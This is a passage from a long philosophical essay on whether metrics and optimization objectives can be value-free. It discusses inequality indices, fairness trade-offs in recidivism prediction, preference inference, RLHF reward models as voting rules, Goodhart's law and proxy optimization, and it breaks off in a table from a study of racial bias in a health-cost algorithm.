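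Scientists can misuse this freedom by imposing a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or by failing to notice that they have made a value judgment. Alexandrova heard of a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" To prevent such mistakes, she asks scientists to state their assumptions and check whether their results hold under all the main definitions. If they don't, the people affected should help choose the definition.

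The check works well for the three societies. Every metric that respects the principle of transfers puts C last, so a researcher can report that result without defending any particular value of ε. She can't do the same for A and B. In research on well-being, Alexandrova cites a 2010 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton that high income improved people's evaluations of their lives but not their emotional well-being. (In 2023 Kahneman and two other researchers concluded that happiness does keep rising with income for most people, so these two measures may conflict less than Alexandrova supposed.)

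### Is there a true value that nobody knows?

A defender of the measurement view can accept these examples and reply that we are only ignorant of the correct value. Perhaps the correct ε is 1.3, so that A really is less unequal than B, and officials who choose 2 are making a mistake they can't detect. Richardson concedes in his encyclopedia article that all values might be comparable on one scale, even if we have very poor access to it.

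Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, which is separate from his moral realism, could support the idea of a hidden true value. He argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so if you remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, there is one particular grain whose removal means it is no longer a heap. "Less unequal" could have such a boundary too.

If ε only describes how quickly extra income adds less to people's happiness, researchers can estimate it. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell did this in 2008 using large surveys and arrived at about 1.26, which would make A less unequal. But their estimate settles the choice of ε only for someone who wants the greatest total happiness. Someone who thinks a gain in happiness matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off will want a higher value, and a survey of happiness can't show that she is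 wrong.

If happiness doesn't determine the true value, it is hard to see what does. The officials' own judgments only placed it between 1 and 2. Williamson thinks that how people use a vague word fixes its boundary, though in a way too complicated to trace. This position is coherent, but it would make the true value of ε depend on small accidents in how people talk. Officials who want to treat the poor fairly would have little reason to care about those accidents.

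They would have to choose a value anyway, since they couldn't look up the true one. So even if the measurement view is right that a true value exists, the completion view might still be a better guide to choosing. Defenders of the completion view usually go further and claim that there was no true value to find between 1 and 2. The argument about accidents of usage makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

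### Were the agreed principles chosen too?

The opposite worry, from the constitutive view, is that even the settled part of the target results from older decisions. Economists adopted the principle of transfers, and not everyone shares it. In research published in 1992, Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked students to compare pairs of income distributions, and many of the answers violated the principle.

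Suppose a statistics office announced that taking 5 thousand from one of the two people on 13 thousand in society A and giving it to the other had made incomes more equal. Most people would think the office had misunderstood what "equal" means, and adopting a new metric would not make its claim true. If the office instead announced that it was changing ε from 1 to 2, people might object, but they could hardly say it had misunderstood the word.

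Amiel and Cowell's results do suggest that the settled part is smaller than economists assumed, and it may differ between groups. A group that rejected the principle of transfers would have more left to decide. To tell how much of a target is settled, someone therefore has to find out what the people concerned already accept, because this can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

Richardson's later work gives decisions a larger role. Cruft (2023) explains in *Moral powers and the moral community* that Richardson now thinks people can create new moral norms, and so settle questions that had no definite answer before. The process starts when one person has a right that is too vague to show another person exactly what he must do. The two work out together how to respect it, other people come to accept their solution, and eventually the whole moral community ratifies it. If morality develops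 this way, some of the principles that now limit the choice of a metric may have started as somebody's solution to a practical problem.

Kantian constructivists go further, holding that the basic principles of practical reason bind us because we commit ourselves to them whenever we will anything at all (Wallace and Kiesewetter, *Practical Reason*, 2024). The principle of transfers can't bind us in this way, since many of the students in Amiel and Cowell's study evidently made choices without committing themselves to it.

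The completion view can allow that people chose many of the principles they now rely on. It requires only that something is settled before the present choice of metric, whether or not people originally chose it. Even in Richardson's story, the two people begin with a right that neither of them invented. People also objected to some having far more than others long before Dalton wrote about transfers, much as they could tell hot from cold before anyone built a thermometer.

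## Can facts and logic alone select a metric?

People's existing goals often rule out some metrics but leave several others. Whether evidence or mathematics can settle the choice among those without a value judgment depends on what choices a metric requires and whether each has a correct answer.

### The choices behind an objective

Laufer and colleagues divide the work of optimizing into four stages (modelling, measurement, computing and application) and find choices at every one.

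Modelling starts with choosing what to count. In one example, a company that makes custom shirts looks for the cheapest cloth and finds it at a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company may not have known about the conditions, or someone there may have known and left them out on purpose. The optimization problem is the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell carelessness from malice by reading it.

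The modeller also has to decide whether to put a value in the objective or in a constraint. A city could hire private bus companies, which maximize profit under a contract that guarantees some service to poor neighbourhoods, or it could run the buses itself and maximize access to transport within a fixed budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but they can lead to very different levels of service, and facts about roads and fares don't determine which one to use. Putting a value in the objective isn't always better, since a carmaker that put safety above everything else would build a car that never moved.

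Facts settle some modelling choices. Suppose a transport authority decides how many lanes to reserve for shared cars, and only then what toll to charge. The toll changes how many cars use the road, and therefore how useful the reserved lanes are. Treating the two decisions as separate is a factual mistake about traffic, whatever the authority's values are.

Measurement choices can be mistaken in the same way. Investors who tried Harry Markowitz's method for choosing the best portfolio found that it did worse than splitting the money equally. The assets with the highest estimated returns also tended to have the largest measurement errors, so the method put too much money into them. Anyone who wants a good return has a factual reason to correct for this.

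At the computing stage, many problems are too hard to solve exactly. Analysts solve an easier version or use an algorithm that guarantees a result within some factor of the best one. They can prove mathematically that a delivery route is at most twice as long as the shortest possible route, but not that this is good enough, which may depend on whether the route is for parcels or ambulances.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether to act on the result. Calling it "optimal" isn't enough to justify acting on it, because the word doesn't show what the analyst left out, which values she turned into constraints, or how close she came to an exact solution.

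### Defaults that look neutral

Giving everything equal weight doesn't spare an analyst from judging what matters most, because the effect of equal weights depends on the units. Suppose the health authority compares two ways of seeing a doctor. One involves a 3-kilometre walk and a 1-hour wait, and the other a 1-kilometre walk and a 2-hour wait. If the analyst adds kilometres to hours, the totals are 4 and 3, so the option with the shorter walk comes out better. If she adds kilometres to minutes, the totals are 63 and 121, so the option with the shorter wait comes out better. Changing the units changes nothing for the patients, but it makes a kilometre count as much as a minute instead of an hour.

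A common remedy is to rescale each quantity so that the best available figure becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1, but the winner can then depend on an option that nobody would choose. With only the original two options, the result is a tie, with a total of 1 each. Adding a 5-kilometre walk with a 2-hour wait doubles the range of distances, so the 3-kilometre walk scores only 0.5 and the option with the shorter wait wins. If the added option is instead a 3-kilometre walk with a 5-hour wait, the option with the shorter walk wins by 0.25 to 1.

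The analyst could multiply the walk by the wait instead of adding them. The products are 3 and 2, so the shorter walk wins, whatever the units. But she would be assuming that halving the walk always makes up for doubling the wait, and a patient with no wait would get a perfect score of zero however far she had to walk. Squaring the wait before multiplying also makes the units irrelevant, but it reverses the result, to 3 against 4. So the requirement that units shouldn't matter is a good logical reason to reject simple addition, but it doesn't determine how much waiting matters compared with walking.

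Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, treats every mistake as equally bad, and people rarely think that. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) discusses programs that rate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating somebody high risk.

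These estimates lead to very different cutoffs. Let q be the probability that a defendant will reoffend, and let missing a reoffender be k times as bad as a false alarm. A low rating then has an expected harm of q × k and a high rating has an expected harm of 1 − q, so the high rating is better whenever q is greater than 1/(1 + k). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50 percent. It falls to about 28 percent if k is 2.6 and to about 6 percent if k is 15. A defendant with a 20 percent risk would therefore be rated low if k is 2.6 and high if k is 15, even if everyone accepted the prediction.

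Reducing the total error across several estimates can make some of them worse. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, recall a theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate at least three unrelated quantities, such as a river's depth, a moth's weight and the price of tea, and her readings of them have random errors of the same typical size. She could estimate each quantity from its own readings alone, but James and Stein showed that she can always reduce the expected total of the squared errors by letting each estimate depend on the other readings too. Kloumann and Tygert conclude that a single number is not enough. That seems too strong, since someone who cares about the total should welcome the improvement. But a merchant who cares only about the price of tea might get a worse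 estimate.

### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that even accepting a factual claim requires a value judgment. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he set aside the familiar point that scientists use values to choose their subjects, because a defender of neutrality can say that the choice comes before the science.

Rudner's own argument is that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison, but we could accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians make this decision when they choose a significance level, which limits how often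 they will reject a true hypothesis. Rudner quotes a textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

Rudner argued that a scientist who only reports how probable a hypothesis is, and lets others decide whether to accept it, still accepts another hypothesis, namely that the probability is what she says it is.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, gives a better version of the reply. A scientist who isn't sure of the probability can make a weaker claim, such as giving a range, saying that an outcome is consistent with everything known so far, or stating what follows if one accepts a certain risk of error. The philosopher Heather Douglas had objected that any such statement is still a little uncertain, and that ignoring this uncertainty is a moral judgment. Betz answers that the scientist can keep weakening her claim until it is as certain as "plutonium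 is toxic" or "coal burns". Policy makers rely on claims like these all the time, and nobody thinks a chemist has to weigh moral consequences before asserting them. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest, authors might report only that a process is poorly understood, and at the highest they can give a full probability distribution.

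Critics doubt that advisers can avoid value judgments in this way. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument had problems but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. For instance, an adviser who must call a risk either "low" or "medium" may have to consider which mistake would be worse. Betz himself admits that scientists may lack the time or ability to identify every uncertainty, but he regards this as a practical obstacle to an ideal they should still try to approach.

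Betz seems right about reports, which can contain many conditional claims. But a court has to either detain a defendant or release him, and an authority with money for one clinic has to choose where to build it. If the analyst reports only probabilities, someone else has to set the cutoff, and that person has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. Betz wants this arrangement because he thinks elected decision makers should choose how much risk to take. It keeps the analyst neutral, but the cutoff still depends on values.

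### When measures of fairness conflict

If no single measure is neutral, an analyst could try to satisfy several at once. As Champion noted, this is often impossible for measures of fairness, and Chouldechova proved why. Her study of COMPAS showed that better engineering could not have removed the source of the dispute between its critics and its makers.

Four quantities matter for each group of defendants. The base rate, p, is the share who go on to reoffend. Precision, which statisticians call positive predictive value or PPV, is the share of people with high-risk ratings who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk. The false-positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk rating anyway. For any program that sorts people into high and low risk,

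false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose two groups have 300 defendants each, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. The program has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Reoffend, rated high risk | 105 | 63 |
| Don't reoffend, rated high risk | 70 | 42 |
| Precision | 105 of 175 (60%) | 63 of 105 (60%) |
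| Miss rate | 45 of 150 (30%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| False-positive rate | 70 of 150 (**47%**) | 42 of 210 (**20%**) |

The program correctly flags more reoffenders in group A because group A has more of them. To keep precision at 60 percent, it must also falsely flag more people there, out of a smaller number who do not reoffend. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Any program with equal precision for both groups therefore had to have unequal rates of false alarms or of misses, unless it made no false alarms.

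A designer could give up equal precision instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with the same base rates, in which a given score means the same probability of reoffending in both groups. With a cutoff of 50 percent for everyone, the false-positive rate is 26.7 percent in the first group and 9.3 percent in the second. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 30 percent makes the false-positive and false-negative rates nearly equal across the groups. But the court would treat a 40 percent risk as high in the second group and low in the first. By Chouldechova's formula, precision in the second group would fall to about 54 percent, compared with 73 percent in the first.

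The formula doesn't show which measure the designer should give up, or that unequal false-positive rates are unfair. Suppose the police arrest 200 more people from group A, all harmless, and the program correctly rates them all low risk. The group's false-positive rate falls to 70 out of 350, or 20 percent. All three measures are now equal for the two groups, although the only change is the arrest of 200 harmless people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses this arithmetic to argue that the false-positive rate is a poor proxy for a group's well-being. It adds that making predictions worse can sometimes lower the rate, so that a court detains merely unlucky people instead of those who pose the greatest risk.

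How much an error harms someone also depends on how the rating is used. Chouldechova points out that some courts use high-risk ratings to decide who gets help. In those courts, a false positive is closer to a benefit than a penalty, so the group with more false positives may have no grievance. She writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Her theorem supports this, because it would hold even in a society that cared about none of these measures.

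A measure's popularity also does not show that it is the right one. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Ricky Mouser observes that researchers tend to copy the measures in the best-known papers. A measure may become popular because it is simple to calculate or comes with an interesting dataset, neither of which has much to do with fairness.

### Can behaviour reveal the right weights?

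An analyst can't learn the weights just by watching people, because behaviour doesn't reveal anyone's preferences without assumptions about how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Economists and computer scientists often infer preferences from behaviour. For example, if residents regularly walk an extra kilometre to avoid an hour's wait, they might use that to estimate how residents compare the two.

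Suppose a woman walks past one clinic every month to visit another that is farther away. She may prefer the second clinic and be good at getting what she wants. She may want a short journey but go to the second clinic out of habit. Or, absurdly, she may hate the second clinic and always do the opposite of what would satisfy her. All three explanations fit what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An explanation fits if

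planner(R) = observed behaviour

Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour regardless. More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually deal with such problems, doesn't work either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some silly explanations come very close to that limit. One gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. A realistic account of her desires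 and biases has to be longer, because it separates what she wants from the mistakes she makes. Reversing both parts of that account, so that she wants the opposite and plans to fail, makes it hardly any longer.

(The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the realistic account was the shortest program of all, but she would need to know which account was realistic first.)

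The robot that inferred Alice's dislike of grass made an assumption of this kind. It assumed that she tends to write functions that serve her purposes, so it arrived at a probability of 89 percent. If it had assumed that she tends to write functions that defeat her purposes (β = −0.5 instead of 0.5), the same evidence would have reduced the probability to about 2 percent.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions "normative" and compare their result with Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is partly misleading, because most assumptions in science also go beyond what anyone can observe, and "she is not trying to fail" is hardly a moral claim. Other assumptions are closer to ethics. If a smoker says he wants to quit and then lights a cigarette, an analyst has to decide whether the craving is one of his preferences or an obstacle to them, and people with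 different ideas of a good life may decide differently. The theorem doesn't show that preferences are unreal or unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that humans must share many of the necessary assumptions.

AI companies make similar assumptions when they train chatbots on human judgments. They show people pairs of responses and ask which one is better. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard model assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these choices are not ground truth, because they depend on instructions, culture and time pressure. For example, if many people prefer confident answers that are wrong, treating their mistakes as random noise won't remove them.

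### Combining different people's preferences

Even if the analyst knew what each person wanted, she would still have to combine their preferences. Standard chatbot training combines them without anyone having to choose a rule. Engineers fit a formula, called a reward model, that scores each response, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when people disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's data, the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count.

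*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a response's Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose five people rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
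|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| B | 2 of 5 | | 5 of 5 | **70%** |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | | 20% |

B has the highest Borda score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

The reward model gets the same ranking because of how engineers fit it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

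The fitting procedure adjusts the rewards until no small change would improve the predictions. Each response's average predicted win rate then equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the highest Borda score also has the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

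Small technical decisions can change the winner. Suppose C is a clumsier wording of B. If the engineers had left it out, A would have won three votes to two. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-copies as a particular problem for chatbots, which can easily produce many versions of the same answer. They also note that many companies replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. A would then win even with C included. By taking this step, which they might think of as cleaning the data, engineers choose between two theories of what a group wants.

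The Borda count also gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of low-income students who care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of American financial aid. Suppose that one student in five would gain 10 points of benefit from a response that mentions the grants, and that the others would each lose 1 point from reading about them. The average student would gain 1.2 points, but the response without the information would get the higher score because four out of five students prefer it.

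The Borda count may still be a reasonable rule. It tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which may be what a company wants from a chatbot with millions of users. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every response any score, so real systems follow the rule only approximately. If people share a single standard and differ only through random slips of the kind the model assumes, the same procedure recovers that standard and is a measurement, as the measurement view holds. It settles disputes only when people really disagree, and the training procedure treats both cases alike.

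Recent papers mostly accept the theorem and debate what to use instead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses a method that looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a lottery between responses. Some companies skip the separate reward model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this leaves the same problem, because it supplies no theory of whose preferences count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that these training methods "are not value-neutral optimization procedures". The theorem supports this conclusion for groups whose members disagree, because an engineer who combines their preferences is using a voting rule, even without intending to.

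### Where facts can select a metric

Facts can settle much more of the choice when nobody uses the metric to decide what to do. Biologists and economists often use optimization to describe how animals or firms behave, and Laufer and colleagues leave such work out of their critique for this reason. A biologist might suppose that a bird forages in whatever way gains it the most energy per minute. If a formula that also includes danger from hawks predicts the bird's movements better, she has a factual reason to switch. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because explanations that fit all of the bird's behaviour make the same predictions about it. But the biologist hasn't shown that gaining energy is good, or that anybody should help the bird do it.

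Facts can also select a metric once people agree on an end. Kloumann and Tygert, who otherwise oppose single objectives, accept that one may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner wants a clean floor and can test whether optimizing for dust collected or area covered produces one. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) suggests that policy advisers state society's values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several sets of policies for different goals. This is close to what Weber wanted, and it works if the premises are specific enough to determine which metric to use.

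However, agreement can be narrower than it looks. The shirt company and its customers may all want cheap cloth, but the factory workers are worse off for it. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) argue that analysts need to look for such third parties deliberately, since they often fall outside the problem the analyst set out to solve.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that machine learning can't avoid values even in principle. This challenges the most ambitious exception, which is for choices that an analyst can defend on epistemic grounds, meaning reasons to do with finding the truth. Data never determine a single general rule, so a program that learns from examples needs further assumptions, such as a preference for simple rules. Johnson thinks designers will have to appeal to social values to justify these assumptions, and that an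 assumption can contain such values without anyone noticing. For example, treating the male body as standard looked like a harmless simplification in trials of a sleeping drug. The trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and after regulators approved the drug, women took doses that were too high.

In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg replies that designers often have good epistemic reasons for their assumptions. For example, when Yann LeCun and colleagues built a program to read handwritten digits in 1989, they assumed that a pattern detector useful in one part of an image would probably be useful in other parts. People can check this assumption whatever their politics. Sterkenburg also appeals to theorems. If a program picks, from a sufficiently limited set of rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on enough representative examples, that rule will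 probably do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the set. A designer who wants accurate predictions can rely on that proof without consulting her values.

This is a good answer to the claim that values determine everything. But Sterkenburg doesn't claim that machine learning is free of values, and he thinks practical considerations always play a part. LeCun's team trained their program to minimize squared errors partly because the simple count of mistakes doesn't work with the usual training method. More importantly for metrics, Sterkenburg's main argument treats the choice of how to score errors as part of stating the problem, before the epistemic reasons apply, though he admits that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. His reply is therefore a better defense of the methods designers use to reach a goal than of the goal itself, since a theorem can show how to make few mistakes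 but not whether wrongly jailing one person is worse than wrongly releasing another.

### What "free of values" can mean

A claim that a metric is value-free may be about why someone chose it or about what would justify choosing it. Sterkenburg borrows this distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward. In her example, a politician who owns a nursing home votes for better health benefits for the elderly because he will make money from them, but there may still be a good case for the benefits. Similarly, an analyst might choose a metric only because her employer likes the results, and it might still be the best predictor of what everyone wants to predict. Another analyst might have no stake in the outcome, but her metric isn't neutral if she can't justify its weights without saying whose interests matter more.

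The phrase can also describe a limited professional ideal. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel states this ideal as the rule that scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic value judgments "as much as possible" when they make genuinely scientific choices. An analyst who makes only conditional claims about the clinic sites can meet this standard, but one who adds kilometres to hours and presents the total as a fact about convenience does not.

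But every formula for siting the clinic involves a judgment about how much each household's journey matters compared with its neighbours'. An authority that counts all journeys equally has made such a judgment, and so has one that counts only the longest. The household at kilometre 10 may wrongly take "free of values" to mean that nobody had to make one.

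## Can a metric be shown to be wrong?

Even if choosing a metric takes a value judgment, the people who chose it may later find that they chose badly. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart described one way this happens. Writing about British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. This idea is now called Goodhart's law, and its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

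The law makes sense on the measurement view, because a measure that used to track something else can stop tracking it. It is harder to explain if choosing the metric defines the target.

### What Goodhart's law presupposes

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi, fearing plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. People handed in many, and some started breeding rats to earn more. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call this proxy failure. They argue that whenever people reward or select by an imperfect proxy for a goal, they create pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to that goal, though the failure is often only partial.

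The policy failed because the officials wanted fewer live rats in the city, and had wanted that before they offered the reward. If their target had been dead rats, breeding rats would have been a good way to reach it. A defender of the constitutive view could say that the officials had chosen this earlier aim too. That may be true, but they still had a target before they had the metric, and the metric could fail to serve it.

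Mathematical versions of the law make the same assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses separate symbols for the intended goal, the metric and the discrepancy between them. It classifies cases by what happens to the goal as someone pushes the metric higher. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends largely on whether extreme scores come mainly from the goal or from the discrepancy.

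Suppose a ministry uses a score to find the country's best clinic, and the score equals each clinic's quality, from 0 to 10, plus an error. If the errors are tiny, the clinic with the top score will be excellent. But if rare typing errors add anything up to thousands of points, the top score probably belongs to a clinic with a typing error, which may be no better than average. Searching harder for high scores is then useless, which is the "weak" version of Goodhart's law. If badly run clinics make most of the typing errors, the top scorers are worse than average and the ministry would do better to pick at random, which is the "strong" version. The ministry can't tell which case it is in without some idea of quality apart from the score.

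### A model of what gets left out

The philosopher Neth asks when maximizing a proxy does harm. He uses a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They designed it for machines whose instructions cover only part of what people want, but it applies equally well to a government or a university department.

The model describes the state of the world, s, as a list of features, such as how much happiness and how much beauty there is. Each feature i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. True value, u(s), depends on all the features. The proxy, û(s), depends on only some of them, and having more of any feature it includes always raises it. Resources are limited, and more of any feature costs more, so the optimizer's problem is to

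maximize û(s), subject to c(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every feature i

Here c is a cost function that rules out states requiring more resources than are available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles into a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the proxy leaves out beauty, and the optimizer has finished with some beauty left. It could still remove a little beauty without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase happiness, which would raise the proxy. This contradicts the assumption that it had finished.

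In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is affordable if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has equal amounts of both. Each term is then 10, so x and y are both about 3.32, and true value is about 6.64. Now suppose people start with 3 of each and maximize happiness alone, because beauty is hard to measure. They might follow this path:

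| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | **6.58** |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| **4.25** | 0 | 4.25 |

An optimizer that counts only happiness first uses up spare resources, and life improves. After that, it can increase happiness only by giving up beauty, and each unit of beauty it gives up adds less happiness than the one before. It gives up even the last unit, which adds less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

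Someone who starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty does better. Her true value starts at 4 and ends at 4.25, so maximizing the proxy leaves her slightly better off than doing nothing. She would have reached 6, though, if she had stopped at 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty.

Leaving a feature out can even be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, true value is x + 2y and people can choose any combination in which x + y is at most 5. Their best choice is to put everything into y, and they would make the same choice if they maximized a proxy that counts only y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal".

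### How much people have to agree on

Showing that a proxy is harmful requires a further premise about what is valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called compactness. It requires, roughly, that changing the world further and further in any direction eventually either exceeds the budget or lowers value below any given level. They proved that under this condition, maximizing an incomplete proxy can do any amount of damage if an omitted feature can fall low enough.

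Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. The happiness and beauty example satisfies it, but the person who started with 2 of each still gained, because beauty couldn't fall below zero. The condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy could obviously still do harm in such a world.

One of the two replacements he suggests, Minimal Balance, requires that every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. When this holds, maximizing the proxy never leads to the best state. The example satisfies this condition because its best state contains 3.32 units of beauty.

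Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are today. A person who starts with 2 units of each feature does not meet this condition, but a person who starts with 3 of each does, because her current state is worth 6 and no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

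Neither condition requires exact amounts of value. For Minimal Balance, people only have to know which states are best. Actual Balance requires an order from worse to better, but Neth notes that the order can have gaps. It only compares the present state with states that lack the omitted feature altogether. This helps the completion view. Officials who can't decide between two values of an inequality parameter may still be certain that losing every public park would be worse than the present, whatever it did for incomes. They can then reject a metric that would eventually lead there, even if their other wishes are too indefinite for them to choose a replacement.

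But Actual Balance is a judgment about what matters. Someone who doesn't care about beauty will reject it, and the theorem gives her no reason to change her mind. Neth shows that people who hold certain values should not maximize certain metrics indefinitely, but the argument assumes those values.

An inaccurate metric can also be worth using. In the example, maximizing happiness alone ends about 2.4 units short of the best state. If finding out how much beauty matters and measuring it would lose people more than those 2.4 units, they would do better to keep the crude proxy.

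The model covers only one kind of inaccuracy. A proxy can also include everything that matters but weigh it badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) discusses people who value 2a + b and an optimizer that maximizes a + 2b. With the same budget as in Neth's example, the result is worth about 9.2 to them, when they could have had 10.2. That loss is mild, but an optimizer that put nearly all the weight on b would leave them with a state worth only about 4.25.

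Neth's results also concern where optimization ends, not how quickly it gets there, so optimizing a proxy might do good for years. He considers a cautious policy of maximizing the proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. People can follow this policy only if they can tell that things are getting worse without relying on the proxy. That can be difficult because the effects may be slow to appear, or a natural disaster may be to blame. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a more ambitious remedy, in which people keep changing which features the proxy includes, but this requires knowing how much every feature matters at every stage, and people who knew that would hardly need a proxy. So to catch a bad metric in practice, people need some other source of evidence about the target.

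### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

Researchers had such evidence in a case from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose the patients. The industry estimates that software of this type scores about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used program. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent.

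Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. To estimate how this affected who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

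The program did not use patients' race, and it was good at predicting how much each patient's care would cost, which was the task its designers had set. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the scores were about equally accurate for both. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them. Whatever the reason, a program that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

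The researchers then trained three programs of their own on the same patients, changing only the label, which is the outcome a program learns to predict. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3 percent of patients each program ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

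| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
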